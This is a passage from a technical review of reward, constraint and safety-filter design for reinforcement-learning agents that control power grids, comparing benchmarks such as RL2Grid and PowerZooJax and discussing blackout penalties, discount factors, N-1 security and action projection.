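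For each line, O is 1 if the flow exceeds the limit, and D is 1 if the simulator has disconnected the line because of an overload. Disconnections for maintenance or by the opponent do not count. The total over the episode must stay below a threshold.

The paper's main text sets the LSI threshold to 0, but its appendix lists 0 for TLO and 50 for LSI. An episode ends at the first LSI violation, so its LSI total cannot exceed 2, and a threshold of 50 would have no effect. The two labels are probably swapped in the appendix.

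Marchesini and colleagues tested both versions on the 14-substation grid with 50 topology actions, using a Lagrangian form of proximal policy optimization (PPO). Without constraints, ordinary PPO kept the grid running for 74% of the month, or 99% when it followed a rule to take no action while every line was below 95% of its limit. The March 2025 version shows the constrained results only as training curves. The constrained agents failed to control the grid effectively and often exceeded their constraint thresholds. They also overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained agents, even though the overload constraint was meant to reduce overloading.

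Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the constrained agents had trouble learning to perform well at all, so they also failed to avoid overloads. They did not test this explanation, and it does not account for why learning was harder. In the LSI version, the agent receives the safety cost only when the episode ends. An agent that causes a blackout already loses all its later rewards, so this cost adds little new information.

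The TLO version may encourage blackouts. With the weights chosen for RL2Grid, the reward for one step is at most 0.4 (0.1 for survival and 0.3 for spare line capacity), so once the multiplier passes 0.4, a step with one overloaded line lowers the agent's total. If the agent expects the overload to continue, it can improve its score by letting the grid fail early, because the episode ends, safety costs stop accumulating, and the blackout has no separate cost. Experiments have not established whether this happened, but a designer can avoid the risk by giving a blackout the same cost as a violation at every remaining step.

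### PowerZooJax's transmission task

Lagrangian training did much better in PowerZooJax, which Pan and colleagues built to run both the simulator and the learning algorithm on a graphics processor. In its transmission task, one agent controls 54 generators on a 118-bus grid with 186 lines. An episode covers one day in 48 half-hour steps. At each step the agent decides which generators should be on and chooses a preferred output for each. A solver then calculates the final outputs, using a linear model of power flow and taking line limits into account.

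The reward is the negative of operating cost. One safety cost measures overloads in megawatts, and the other measures how far spare generating capacity falls below a 5% reserve. Both have a threshold of zero. Pan and colleagues trained on demand, wind and solar data for Great Britain from April to December 2025 and tested on data from the following three months. They compared a Lagrangian version of PPO with PPO trained on operating cost alone, using five random seeds for each. They also tested two fixed rules. *Merit order* switches on the cheapest generators until capacity covers demand plus the reserve, and ignores line limits. *All-on* keeps every generator running.

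The percentages in the table are shares of half-hour steps. The last two columns come from stress tests, one with every line limit cut to 85% and one with demand 15% higher.

| Method | Cost per day | Reserve too low | Overloads | Overloads, lower line limits | Overloads, higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, cost only | £1.58 million | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Merit order | £2.89 million | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
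| Lagrangian PPO | £3.50 million | 0% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All-on | £4.34 million | 0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Compared with the cost-only agent, the Lagrangian agent reduced overloads from about 36% of steps to 6% and eliminated reserve shortfalls, but its operating cost was more than twice as high. The total overload fell even more, from 248 MW to 1.8 MW per day, or from roughly 15 MW to 0.6 MW per overloaded step. Because the safety cost is measured in megawatts of overload, removing large overloads reduced it most, and small ones remained.

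The constrained method still did not meet its constraint, and neither did any other method. Keeping every generator on led to fewer overloads in all three tests, but cost 24% more under normal conditions. Even under that rule, 3.5% of steps were overloaded, which suggests that some overloads were beyond the agent's control. The solver also stops after 200 iterations, so small errors in its results may account for some of these overloads.

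With lower line limits, the Lagrangian agent's overload rate rose to 15.6%, although its operating cost stayed the same. The agent had learned to trade off cost against overloads under the original limits, and the multiplier does not adapt after training. Meeting a threshold in training therefore does not guarantee that the agent will meet it under other conditions.

Pan and colleagues did not train an agent with a fixed overload penalty on this task, so their comparison shows that an agent with safety costs is safer than one that ignores safety, but not that adjusting the weight on those costs during training works better than fixing it beforehand.

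### Tasks where the constraint did not help

Two other PowerZooJax tasks give less favourable results. In one, an agent reduces losses on a 33-bus distribution grid by curtailing or delaying the demand of six flexible consumers. The safety cost counts buses with voltages outside 0.94 to 1.06 per unit. PPO trained only on losses did better on both measures than the Lagrangian version:

| Method | Losses per day | Buses out of range, average per step |
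|---|---|---|
| PPO, losses only | 1.94 MWh | 0.0003 |
| Sauté PPO | 1.94 MWh | 0.003 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.41 MWh | 0.017 |
| No control | 2.89 MWh | 0.207 |

Pan and colleagues explain that violations soon became rare, which left little information for updating the multiplier, and that the agent settled on a cautious policy. The two goals also seem to have been aligned. Reducing demand on a distribution grid lowers losses and raises voltages that are too low, so the agent could improve safety without a constraint.

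A constraint only protects against the harms that the designer includes, and neither the reward nor the safety cost here includes undelivered energy. The agent trained only on losses therefore had no reason to limit curtailment. It curtailed about 17 MWh of demand a day, which the grid never delivers later, and saved less than 1 MWh of losses in return. The Lagrangian agent curtailed much less and might have ranked higher under a reward that included the value of lost load.

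In the other task, twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads share control of a 141-bus grid. This comparison does include a fixed penalty for voltage violations. In a stress test with a narrower voltage range, agents with the fixed penalty had violations in 4.9 of the 48 daily steps, and doubling the penalty made no difference. Lagrangian agents had violations in 7.9 steps, not much better than the 8.7 without control. They also had higher losses.

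### A language model that revises past actions

Better training examples can also help a constrained agent. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) applies this idea to Grid2Op's 36- and 118-substation grids. The agent uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a stored record of past steps. One neural network predicts future reward, and another predicts a future safety cost based on the share of buses with a voltage violation and the share of overloaded lines.

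After every 200 training steps, a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, reviews stored steps whose reward was below 0.3. Its prompt lists the overloaded lines, abnormal voltages, lines that the agent cannot switch yet, and the action that went badly. The model then proposes different connections. Grid2Op simulates each valid proposal, and the result goes into the record next to the original step. The language model therefore influences what the agent learns from, but does not write the reward or control the grid after training. Using the language model raised training time from about 5 hours to 35 and memory use from 16 to 80 gigabytes.

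The tests used ten episodes of 72 hours. According to the paper's abstract, the method achieved higher reward, longer survival and lower safety cost than ordinary soft actor-critic, an algorithm called ACE, and versions of both with added safety features. It is unclear how much the constraint contributed. The method penalizes the policy only when the predicted safety cost exceeds 1, but the network that makes the prediction can only output values between 0 and 1. If the code matches this description, the penalty never applies and the multiplier never changes. Even if the multiplier did change, it would affect how the networks learn to predict safety costs, while the penalty on the policy has a fixed weight.

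The definition of safety also changes between training and testing. In training, voltage violations have a weight of 0.9 and overloads 0.1. On the smaller grid, with 59 lines and one voltage per substation, a single voltage violation counts about 15 times as much as a single overload. The reported safety score reverses the weights. The training weights are an odd choice for Grid2Op, where agents mainly influence line flows. To separate the effects of the safety cost and the language model's revisions, the study would need to test the same agent with each alone and with both, using one definition of safety throughout.

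### Why the outcomes differ

RL2Grid and PowerZooJax's transmission task appear to conflict partly because they compare their constrained agents with different baselines. RL2Grid's unconstrained agent already receives a reward for spare line capacity and a fixed penalty for disconnected lines. PowerZooJax's cost-only agent has no safety term, which leaves much more room for a constraint to help. Pan and colleagues did compare Lagrangian training with a fixed penalty on the 141-bus grid, and the fixed penalty worked better. Neither benchmark includes a result where Lagrangian training beats a fixed penalty.

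The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can find a safe policy. In PowerZooJax, the agent can always move towards safety by switching on more generators, and the solver corrects much of the remaining unsafe behavior. Episodes have a fixed length, so the agent cannot avoid safety costs by ending one early. An RL2Grid agent has to find useful sequences among 50 switching actions over about 8,000 steps, and a poor choice can end the episode. If it has not learned to keep the grid running, a rising multiplier penalizes it for overloads it cannot yet prevent.

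The amount of training may also matter. A constrained agent needs extra experience because its objective changes whenever the multiplier does. PowerZooJax completed 20 million steps of the transmission task in under nine minutes, while RL2Grid stopped each run after 48 hours on ordinary processors.

A designer can test whether the changing multiplier helps or hurts by training a second agent with the penalty weight fixed at the value where the multiplier settled. If the second agent does as well, the Lagrangian method was useful mainly for finding the weight. If it does better, the multiplier's changes during training were part of the problem. If both agents fail, the cause is probably the actions, the safety cost or the amount of training.

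## Accounting for rare failures and long horizons

Blackouts are harder to put into a reward than overloads, whether the designer uses penalties or constraints. They are rare, so the agent sees few of them. In Grid2Op a blackout ends the episode, so the episode doesn't include the hours without power that make a blackout so harmful, and losing one consumer ends the episode just as losing the whole grid does. A blackout can also result from an action taken hours earlier. Suppose an agent splits a substation at 2 pm, and the split leaves the agent no way to relieve an overload at the evening peak. If the grid fails at 6:10 pm, the blackout comes 50 five-minute steps after the mistake.

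### Rewards at the end of an episode

Many designers give the agent a fixed negative reward when the grid collapses, and some add a bonus for completing the episode. The table shows twelve designs from the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, with the survey's labels. The second column gives the highest reward each formula allows on an ordinary step, and the last column gives the collapse penalty divided by that reward.

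| Design | Highest reward per step | Collapse | Completion | Penalty in steps of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN-2022 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| HRL-2023, CCMA-2025 | 1 | −0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| DDQN-2019 | 1 | −1 | none | 1 |
| LJNAgent-2024 | 6 | −10 | none | 1.7 |
| A3C-2020 | 59 | −200 | none | 3.4 |
| Curriculum-2023 | 2 | −10 | none | 5 |
| SMAAC-2021, MARL-2023 | 0.1 | −1 | none | 10 |
| BDQN-2024 | 1 | −20 | none | 20 |
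| Binbinchen-2020, PowRL-2022 | 2 | −300 | +500 | 150 |

In A3C-2020, a penalty of 200 is less severe than it looks. It is smaller than the reward from four good steps, because each step's reward adds up the spare capacity of 59 lines.

A collapse also ends all later rewards, so the agent loses more than the explicit penalty. At γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the D3QN-2022 agent loses 100 points in a collapse even though its penalty is zero. For HRL-2023, the penalty of 0.5 adds almost nothing to that loss. In the two designs with a penalty of 300, the penalty is the larger part of the loss. If the most heavily loaded line is typically at 0.8, their agents earn 1.2 per step, so in a collapse they lose 120 in later rewards and 300 in penalty.

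At γ = 0.99, a completion bonus of 500 adds less than 1 to the discounted return when it is more than 618 steps, or about two days, away. In a month-long episode, it therefore has almost no effect for the first four weeks. Over the last two days, the predicted return rises by hundreds of points only because the simulated data are about to run out. If the agent does not observe the date, nothing in its observations accounts for this rise.

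Van der Sar and colleagues tested such a bonus and penalty on the 14-substation grid, adding +500 and −300 to a reward of at most 1 per step. Without an opponent, the share of completed episodes rose from 78.6% to 81.0%, a small difference given only five training runs. With an opponent in training, adding them hurt performance, as the earlier comparison of rewards showed. None of the agents completed a test episode against the opponent, so in training they probably received the bonus very rarely and the penalty at the end of almost every episode, whatever they had done.

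### How far ahead the agent looks

A penalty of 300 that lies 50 steps ahead is worth 300 × γ⁵⁰ today. That value depends heavily on the discount factor:

| γ | Time until a reward's weight halves | Present value of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33 minutes | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 68 minutes | 23 |
| 0.99 | 5.7 hours | 182 |
| 0.999 | 2.4 days | 285 |

Marchesini and colleagues compared discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 for RL2Grid and chose 0.9, although its episodes last a month. At that value, an agent earning RL2Grid's maximum reward of 0.4 per step has a total discounted future reward of 4. A blackout 50 steps ahead would reduce this total by 0.02. The agent could make up for that loss by raising its normalised line-capacity score by 0.07 on a single step.

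RL2Grid agents can still learn to avoid some blackouts, because the reward for spare line capacity falls as soon as the grid comes under strain, giving the agent an early warning within its short horizon. This does not help when every line has spare capacity at 2 pm but demand causes problems four hours later.

A low discount factor makes the return depend on fewer random events, so the agent can estimate it from less experience. The choice of 0.9 came from runs of at most 48 hours, and a longer horizon might have performed better with more training. A designer can compare discount factors on scenarios where the decisive action comes hours before the failure, such as a morning topology change that causes trouble at the evening peak.

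An activation threshold complicates the choice of the discount factor γ, because hours can pass between two decisions. For the same γ, discounting once per decision gives a much longer effective horizon than discounting once per five-minute step.

### When an early blackout pays

Raising the discount factor can create a different problem when the reward consists only of penalties. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1. At γ = 0.99, running the grid forever has a return of −100. If the collapse penalty is 50, an immediate blackout has a return of −50, so the best policy is to black out the grid as soon as possible.

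To prevent this, the collapse penalty must exceed the cost per step divided by 1 − γ. That threshold is 10 at γ = 0.9, so the penalty of 50 is enough, but it rises to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A designer who lengthens the horizon without raising the penalty can therefore turn a safe reward into one that favours blackouts. The risk exists whenever the reward is a negative cost or error and the simulator ends the episode at a failure.

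*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) argues that rewards should be mostly positive, since otherwise an agent may learn to crash the system early to stop accumulating negative rewards. To avoid this, the paper sets the reward to 0 for an illegal or erroneous action and, on other steps, to the share of the maximum possible loss that the grid avoids. The electricity price cancels out of this fraction, leaving total load divided by total generation. The agent receives 0.98 when losses are 2% and 0.97 when they are 3%, so surviving one more step adds about as much reward as cutting losses by one percentage point for 98 steps.

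Another way to get positive rewards is to subtract the operating cost from a constant. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, use C − c(t) on a normal step and 0 in a blackout, where c(t) is the operating cost and C is the cost of a blackout step. For an episode of T steps in which the grid fails after step k, and without discounting, the return is

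Σ (C − c(t)) = T·C − [ Σ c(t) + (T − k)·C ]

Both sums run over the k steps survived. The expression in brackets is the total cost when every remaining step is counted as a blackout. Because T·C is fixed, maximising this return minimises the total cost. The L2RPN competition score also adds a cost for every remaining step.

This removes the incentive to fail early, but it penalizes a blackout on the first day of a month about thirty times as heavily as one on the last day. Real operators restore supply, often within hours. A more realistic design could apply a penalty based on the expected length of the outage and then restart the grid within the same episode. If the simulator cannot do that, a fixed collapse penalty above the threshold is a reasonable substitute.

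### Expected cost and N-1 security

An agent may not prepare for rare events even if its reward has the right horizon and gives it no incentive to fail. Suppose a blackout carries a penalty of 300, and the loss of one particular line will cause a blackout unless the agent has prepared. If the line fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, about once in 35 days, the expected penalty is 0.03 per step. An agent that maximises expected return will not prepare if doing so lowers its reward by 0.05 per step, even though N-1 security requires it.

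Raising the penalty above 500 would change the agent's decision for this line. For a line that fails a tenth as often, the penalty would have to exceed 5,000. The N-1 rule treats both lines alike, so a single penalty can reproduce the rule only if it is high enough for the most reliable line on the list.

The same conflict can be expressed in euros for the city with three 100 MW lines. N-1 security limits the lines to 200 MW in total. Carrying 240 MW would replace 40 MW of local power and save €40 per MWh, which comes to €1,600 an hour, or €14 million a year at constant demand. Suppose one of the lines fails once a year, and the resulting cascade cuts off 240 MW for two hours. At a value of lost load of €5,000 per MWh, the outage costs €2.4 million, so the agent would accept the yearly blackout. At €30,000 per MWh, the outage costs €14.4 million, slightly more than the annual saving.

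The N-1 rule may therefore be too strict for some lines, but operators have to follow it. The calculation uses an average failure rate, which obscures the much higher risk of failure during storms, and it leaves out the chance that the cascade spreads to neighbouring grids.

The agent must also learn the expected cost from samples. In the first example, the cost is zero on 9,999 steps out of 10,000 and 300 on the other, so its standard deviation is about 3 per step. Estimating the average cost of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 90,000 steps, and the agent needs a separate estimate for each kind of situation.

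### Training against an opponent

An opponent that disconnects lines during training gives the agent far more failures to learn from, but it also changes what the agent should do. If the opponent cuts the line once a day on average, the expected penalty in the example rises from 0.03 to 1.04 per step, so preparing at a penalty of 0.05 is clearly worthwhile. Preparing is worthwhile at any attack rate above 1 in 6,000 steps. The attack rate acts as a hidden penalty weight, and the designer should document it with the reward.

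Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues trained agents with and without an opponent on a grid of five substations. They checked the agents without the opponent and counted the training steps until an agent could complete a week-long scenario and kept doing so in all later checks. The table shows the averages, in millions of steps, for two scenarios left out of training. Each agent observes the grid as a plain list of numbers, a graph of substations or a graph of individual components.

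| Observation | Scenario 17, no opponent in training | Scenario 17, opponent | Scenario 19, no opponent in training | Scenario 19, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 1.91 | 0.57 | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| Substation graph | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Component graph | 1.45 | 0.11 | 1.60 | 0.12 |

The opponent helped in every case, but the averages exaggerate the typical gain because an agent that never became stable was counted as taking 6 million steps. The large spread for the component graph is consistent with one failure among five runs, with the other four needing 0.3 to 0.5 million steps. If so, the opponent made learning three or four times as fast and prevented the occasional complete failure.

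On the 14-substation grid, van der Sar and colleagues found a much less favourable trade. The percentages are shares of a month-long episode:

| Agent | Survival without an opponent | Survival with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without an opponent | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| Trained with an opponent | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| Greedy search, no training | 100% | 9.0% |

Training against the opponent extended survival under attack by about seven hours but shortened survival in calm conditions by almost a third of the month. The two agents also used different training settings, so the opponent may not be the only cause of the difference. The greedy search, which simulates each available action and picks the one with the lowest maximum line loading, also failed within three days under attack. This opponent may therefore be too strong to learn from, since an agent whose episodes all end on the second day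 gets no practice with the remaining four weeks.

The opponent can also learn which line to disconnect. Pan, Lee and colleagues trained such an adversary by rewarding it for lowering the grid agent's reward, and limited how often it could attack. They tested it against winners of earlier L2RPN competitions. Even random disconnections cut one winner's average survival on a 118-bus grid from 738 steps to 55. The learned attacks reduced performance by more than 90% and also worked on agents the adversary had never trained against, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses of the grid as well as quirks of one agent.

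The team then trained one of the winning agents further against a fixed copy of the adversary and reports better results both with and without attacks. Starting from a trained agent mattered because training from scratch proved difficult. But an agent trained against a fixed adversary can adapt to that adversary's attack patterns instead of becoming secure in general. The 2026 competition controller that kept the opponent's target lines disconnected is an extreme example.

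Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested their agent on all combinations of up to five initial line losses on a 14-bus grid with 25% more load than usual. The agent scored 95.1 after one loss and 99.1 after five, while an uncontrolled grid scored 70.2 and 0.9. The scores appear to be steps survived. The agent's improvement is surprising, since losing more lines should not make a grid easier to run. The test also did not include an agent trained without an opponent, so it cannot isolate the opponent's effect.

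One reward design includes a survival term, α log(t + 1), where t is the time step, to favour long survival over short-term gains. The term does little to lengthen the agent's horizon, because it rises by less than 0.1α between steps 1,000 and 1,100, and the discount factor still determines how much the agent values those later steps.

For N-1 security, Marchesini and colleagues argue that a simulator should check component failures exhaustively or use an adversary tailored to the agent under test, rather than rely only on random opponents.

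### Oversampling dangerous situations

Designers can also leave the simulator unchanged and make dangerous situations more common in the training data. Van der Sar and colleagues describe several methods. SMAAC-2021 sampled harder episodes more often, with difficulty based on how long the grid survived without control and how well the agent had done so far. BDQN-2024 clustered starting states and sampled them based on difficulty and how often the agent had already visited them. In *prioritised replay*, the algorithm stores past steps and most often reuses those whose outcome differed most from its prediction. D3QN-2022 used this method, and its developers found that it improved the agent.

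Suppose a designer raises the frequency of the dangerous line loss from 1 in 10,000 steps to 1 in 100. The expected penalty rises from 0.03 to 3 per step, as if the penalty for each loss had gone from 300 to 30,000. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each loss only a hundredth as much. The expected penalty is again 0.03, and the agent can estimate it with about 900 steps instead of 90,000. But the agent still won't prepare for the loss, because preparing reduces its reward by 0.05. Corrected oversampling therefore makes learning more efficient but doesn't resolve the conflict with N-1 security. Leaving out the correction can resolve it, but this in effect raises the penalty, and the designer should choose the new value deliberately.

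*Curriculum learning* starts with easy conditions and introduces failures later. Van der Sar and colleagues tested a version in which lines never tripped for the first fifth of training, then tripped only under severe and lasting overloads, and followed the normal rules from just before the halfway point. Performance dropped quickly once the normal rules applied. Without an opponent, the final agents survived 90.1% of steps, compared with 87.3% for ordinary training, a difference the team does not consider significant. When training included an opponent, survival in calm conditions fell from 57.9% to 38.4%. The method cut training time by 15% to 20% without an opponent and by about half with one. An agent that first trains on a grid where overloads have no consequences may learn habits that it later has to unlearn.

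### Simulated line losses in the reward

The designer can avoid waiting for rare failures by computing the penalty from hypothetical ones. At every step, the simulator removes each line on a list in turn, recalculates the flows, and records the highest loading that results, ρ_N-1. The reward then includes

−w · max(0, ρ_N-1 − 1)

In the three-line city, ρ_N-1 is 1.2 when the lines carry 240 MW and 1.0 when they carry 200 MW. If this reduction lowers the rest of the reward by 0.05 per step, it is worthwhile for any penalty weight w above 0.25. The agent receives the penalty on every insecure step, and the weight does not depend on how often a line fails. The formula should use the line rating that applies after an outage.

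The main drawback is computation. A grid with 186 lines needs up to 186 extra power-flow calculations per step, or about 1.5 million in a month-long episode. A faster method uses line outage distribution factors, which estimate what share of a lost line's flow moves to each remaining line. In the city each factor is 0.5, so the flow on a remaining line rises from 80 MW to 80 + 0.5 × 80 = 120 MW. This linear estimate is fast for larger grids but ignores voltage, so the designer can use it to find the most dangerous outages and run the full calculation only for those.

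El Manyari and colleagues' planner minimised this post-outage loading, but the agent's reward did not include it. Other teams have used imitation to teach agents N-1 security. Van der Sar and colleagues describe agents trained to copy an expert program that accounts for the loss of a line. Three of these designs use no reward, and they outperformed a greedy expert while needing less computing time. This suggests that an agent can learn some N-1 behaviour from examples, though imitation can fail in situations the expert never encountered.

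### Tail-risk measures

The designer can also replace the average with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10% of weeks. In a week of 2,016 steps, an agent that prepares at a penalty of 0.05 per step incurs a total penalty of 101. An agent that does not prepare incurs no penalty in most weeks and a penalty of 300 in a week with a line loss. The table gives the resulting penalties for a line that fails once in 10,000 steps and for one that fails once a year.

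| Policy | Average week | Worst 10% of weeks | Worst 1% of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Do not prepare, 1 failure in 10,000 steps | 55 | 300 | 300 |
| Do not prepare, 1 failure a year | 6 | 57 | 300 |

An agent that minimises the average cost over all weeks never prepares for either line to fail. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of only the worst weeks. An agent that minimises it over the worst 10% of weeks prepares for the first line to fail but not the second, and one that minimises it over the worst 1% prepares for either line to fail. CVaR thus makes the agent more cautious without a higher penalty, but the agent's decisions still depend on failure rates. It therefore does not guarantee N-1 security, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, however rarely that component fails.

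A smaller tail also leaves the agent less data to learn from. If CVaR covers the worst 1% of weeks, only 10 of 1,000 training weeks contribute to the estimate. Combining CVaR with corrected oversampling would help because the agent would see more bad weeks. The learning agents described in this section maximise expected return, so their results don't show how well CVaR works in training.

CVaR can also limit the size of overloads, which a chance constraint does not do. Suppose the designer requires flow on the town's 100 MW line to average at most 100 MW over the worst 10% of hours. This rules out the earlier policy of aiming for 150 MW in one hour out of ten. If demand moves the flow by up to 5 MW either way, the highest steady target allowed is 95.5 MW.

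## Enforcing limits outside the reward

An agent trained with constraints can still break a limit, but a separate component can prevent this by changing or blocking the agent's actions before they reach the grid. In the town with the 100 MW line, a short program could cap the flow at 100 MW, whatever the agent requests. The reward could then consist of operating cost alone, without a penalty that has to exceed €40 per MWh in ordinary hours and €280 per MWh when local power is scarce.

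### Masks, projections and simulator checks

An *action mask* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If the policy gives three switching actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, the mask sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Masks work well for limits that a simple rule can check, such as the waiting time before a line can be reconnected. A mask for line loading takes much more computation because it needs a power-flow calculation for every available action. If each calculation takes 10 milliseconds, checking 50 actions takes half a second, but checking the 72,461 actions on one of RL2Grid's largest grids would take 12 minutes, longer than two five-minute steps.

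*Projection* lets the agent choose freely and then replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one:

minimise ‖u − a‖², subject to u being safe

Here a is the action the agent requests and u is the action the grid receives. Suppose two remote plants share the town's line, and the agent requests 80 MW from one and 40 MW from the other. The nearest safe pair is 70 and 30 MW. Projection ignores cost, so it makes this correction even if the first plant is much cheaper and keeping all 80 MW of its output would have been better.

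*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that a suitable distance between actions may not exist when actions are discrete. For instance, it is not obvious whether splitting a substation is nearer to opening one line or another. Some projection methods save time by using a linear estimate of how each action affects the limits. Su and colleagues note that the original version of this method assumes at most one limit is violated at a time. This assumption can fail in a meshed grid, where relieving one line can overload another.

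A *simulator check* tests only the action the agent has chosen. If the simulation predicts a violation, the check replaces the action with a fallback, such as doing nothing or handing control to a conventional controller. This needs one simulation per step, plus any needed to find a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement with masking and projection on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. All three methods kept the systems safe, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. The study did not test a power grid, where finding a safe replacement can be much harder.

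### Operator rules for a calm grid

Human operators mostly leave a grid alone when it is running well. RL2Grid turns this habit into two rules that apply during both training and testing. Under both rules, the agent decides what to do only above an activation threshold of 95%. Below the threshold, the *idle* rule does nothing, while the *recovery* rule restores the original topology. It changes at most one substation per step, starting with the one furthest from its original arrangement.

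Marchesini and colleagues compared these rules for deep Q-learning (DQN), PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). Each cell gives the three algorithms' survival rates in that order.

| Grid | No rule | Idle rule | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.07 / 0.74 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.99 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.97 / 0.16 |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.29 / 0.13 |
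| 118 substations, no opponent | 0.06 / 0.07 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.18 / 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 0.07 / 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.19 / 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.28 / 0.19 |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised PPO's survival from 0.74 to 0.99 and DQN's from 0.07 to 0.86 without changing the reward. The agents improved even though they trained for fewer steps, because the rules slow down each step and every run had the same 48-hour limit. On the larger grids, the best survival was 0.29, or about eight days of the month.

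Marchesini and colleagues conclude that idling works better than restoring the topology, but this holds only on the smallest grid. Restoring the topology did better in all nine comparisons on the larger grids. This might be because an agent there has many more substations that it can leave in a harmful arrangement. The comparison also lacks a controller that follows the rules but acts randomly above 95%, so it does not show how much of the gain depends on learning.

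With these rules, the reward no longer needs a bonus for doing nothing, and the recovery rule also removes the need for a penalty for distance from the reference topology. But the rules also make some useful rewards ineffective. For example, a penalty for insecure N-1 states cannot change the agent's behavior on steps where a rule determines the action. When the city's three lines carry 240 MW, their loading is 0.8, so the idle rule prevents any action, even though losing one line would overload the other two. For the penalty to work, the designer has to let the agent act whenever the grid is insecure, not only when a line is above 95%.

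### What the agent learns from a correction

If a component silently corrects unsafe actions, the agent cannot learn how unsafe they were. With the town's flow capped at 100 MW, requests for 110 and 150 MW both send 100 MW over the line and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It also slows learning, because when every request in a region gives the same result, the agent cannot learn from the return which way to adjust its request. The agent may also come to depend on the correction. If an operator later switches it off, a policy that learned to request 150 MW will send 150 MW.

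The usual remedy is to penalize corrections:

R = r − α · |requested action − executed action|

Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which penalties proportional to the correction often worked better than a constant penalty or none. Krasowski and colleagues also found that a penalty for interventions improved training on their two tasks.

The new weight α is easier to choose than an ordinary penalty weight. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that an optimal agent will never request an action that needs correcting, because the correction reduces its reward. This holds for any positive α if the correction is always active, because the agent can request the corrected action directly and avoid the penalty. In the town, requesting 100 MW earns more reward than requesting 150 MW and being corrected to 100 MW, even if α is only €1 per MW.

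During training, though, algorithms add random variation to the agent's actions so that it can explore. Suppose this moves each request by up to 5 MW either way, with every value equally likely, and the cap still enforces the limit exactly. Each additional megawatt in the agent's target saves €40 when the cap is not active, and costs α when it is. The best target therefore satisfies

40 × (share of requests not corrected) = α × (share corrected)

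| α (€ per MW corrected) | Best target | Requests corrected | Average flow on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.8 MW | 98% | 100.0 MW |
| 40 | 100 MW | 50% | 98.8 MW |
| 400 | 95.9 MW | 9% | 95.9 MW |

The line stays within its limit in all of these cases. A weight that is too high wastes about 4 MW of cheap power, worth €165 an hour, and one that is too low leaves the agent relying on the cap. Either error does far less harm than it would if the reward had to prevent overloads by itself.

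### A safe set with a guarantee

If a controller checks only the next step, it can choose an action that leads to a state where it can no longer avoid breaking a limit. Tabas and Zhang (2021) avoid this for frequency control in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* by calculating a *robust controlled-invariant set* before training. From any state in this set, the controller has at least one action that keeps the grid inside the set, whatever disturbance follows. If the set lies within the operating limits and the grid starts inside it, a controller that always picks such an action never breaks a limit.

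Suppose a battery has to keep the frequency within 0.10 Hz of its nominal value. In each step, the battery can move the frequency by up to 0.05 Hz and changes in load can move it by up to 0.03 Hz, in either direction. If the frequency is 0.09 Hz too high, the battery has to bring the deviation down to 0.07 Hz or less to leave room for the next disturbance. Its safe actions therefore lower the frequency by between 0.02 and 0.05 Hz. If load changes could move the frequency by 0.06 Hz per step, the battery could not always cancel them, so it could not guarantee staying within the limit indefinitely from any starting frequency.

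Tabas and Zhang use a formula called a *gauge map* instead of projecting unsafe actions onto the safe range. Their neural network outputs numbers between −1 and 1, and the gauge map converts these into actions that cover the whole safe range. An output of 0 gives the action of a simple linear controller already known to be safe. In the example, if the linear controller would lower the frequency by 0.036 Hz, outputs of −1, 0 and 1 lower it by 0.05, 0.036 and 0.02 Hz. Each output corresponds to a different action, so the method avoids action aliasing and needs no correction penalty. It also avoids solving an optimization problem at every step.

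The published test used a nine-bus grid with three generators, three controllable devices such as batteries, and three varying loads. The agent trained for 200 episodes of 100 steps, each lasting 0.05 seconds. Its cost function covered frequency deviations, generator angles and control effort, and had no term for broken limits. The agent achieved lower costs than the linear controller while keeping the same guarantee. Tabas and Zhang also trained another agent with a penalty for violations, whose weight they tuned by hand. That agent broke the limits early in training, learned to respect them, and then broke them again in a test with new disturbances.

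Tabas and Zhang's guarantee relies on a linear model of the grid and requires every disturbance to stay within a known bound. The bound has to cover the model's errors as well as changes in load. A wider bound covers more errors but shrinks the safe set, possibly to nothing. The guarantee also assumes that the grid's connections stay the same, and the paper leaves changes in topology to future work. A line outage changes the equations, so the guarantee no longer applies after an outage, when a grid operator may need it most.

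### A runtime check in Grid2Op

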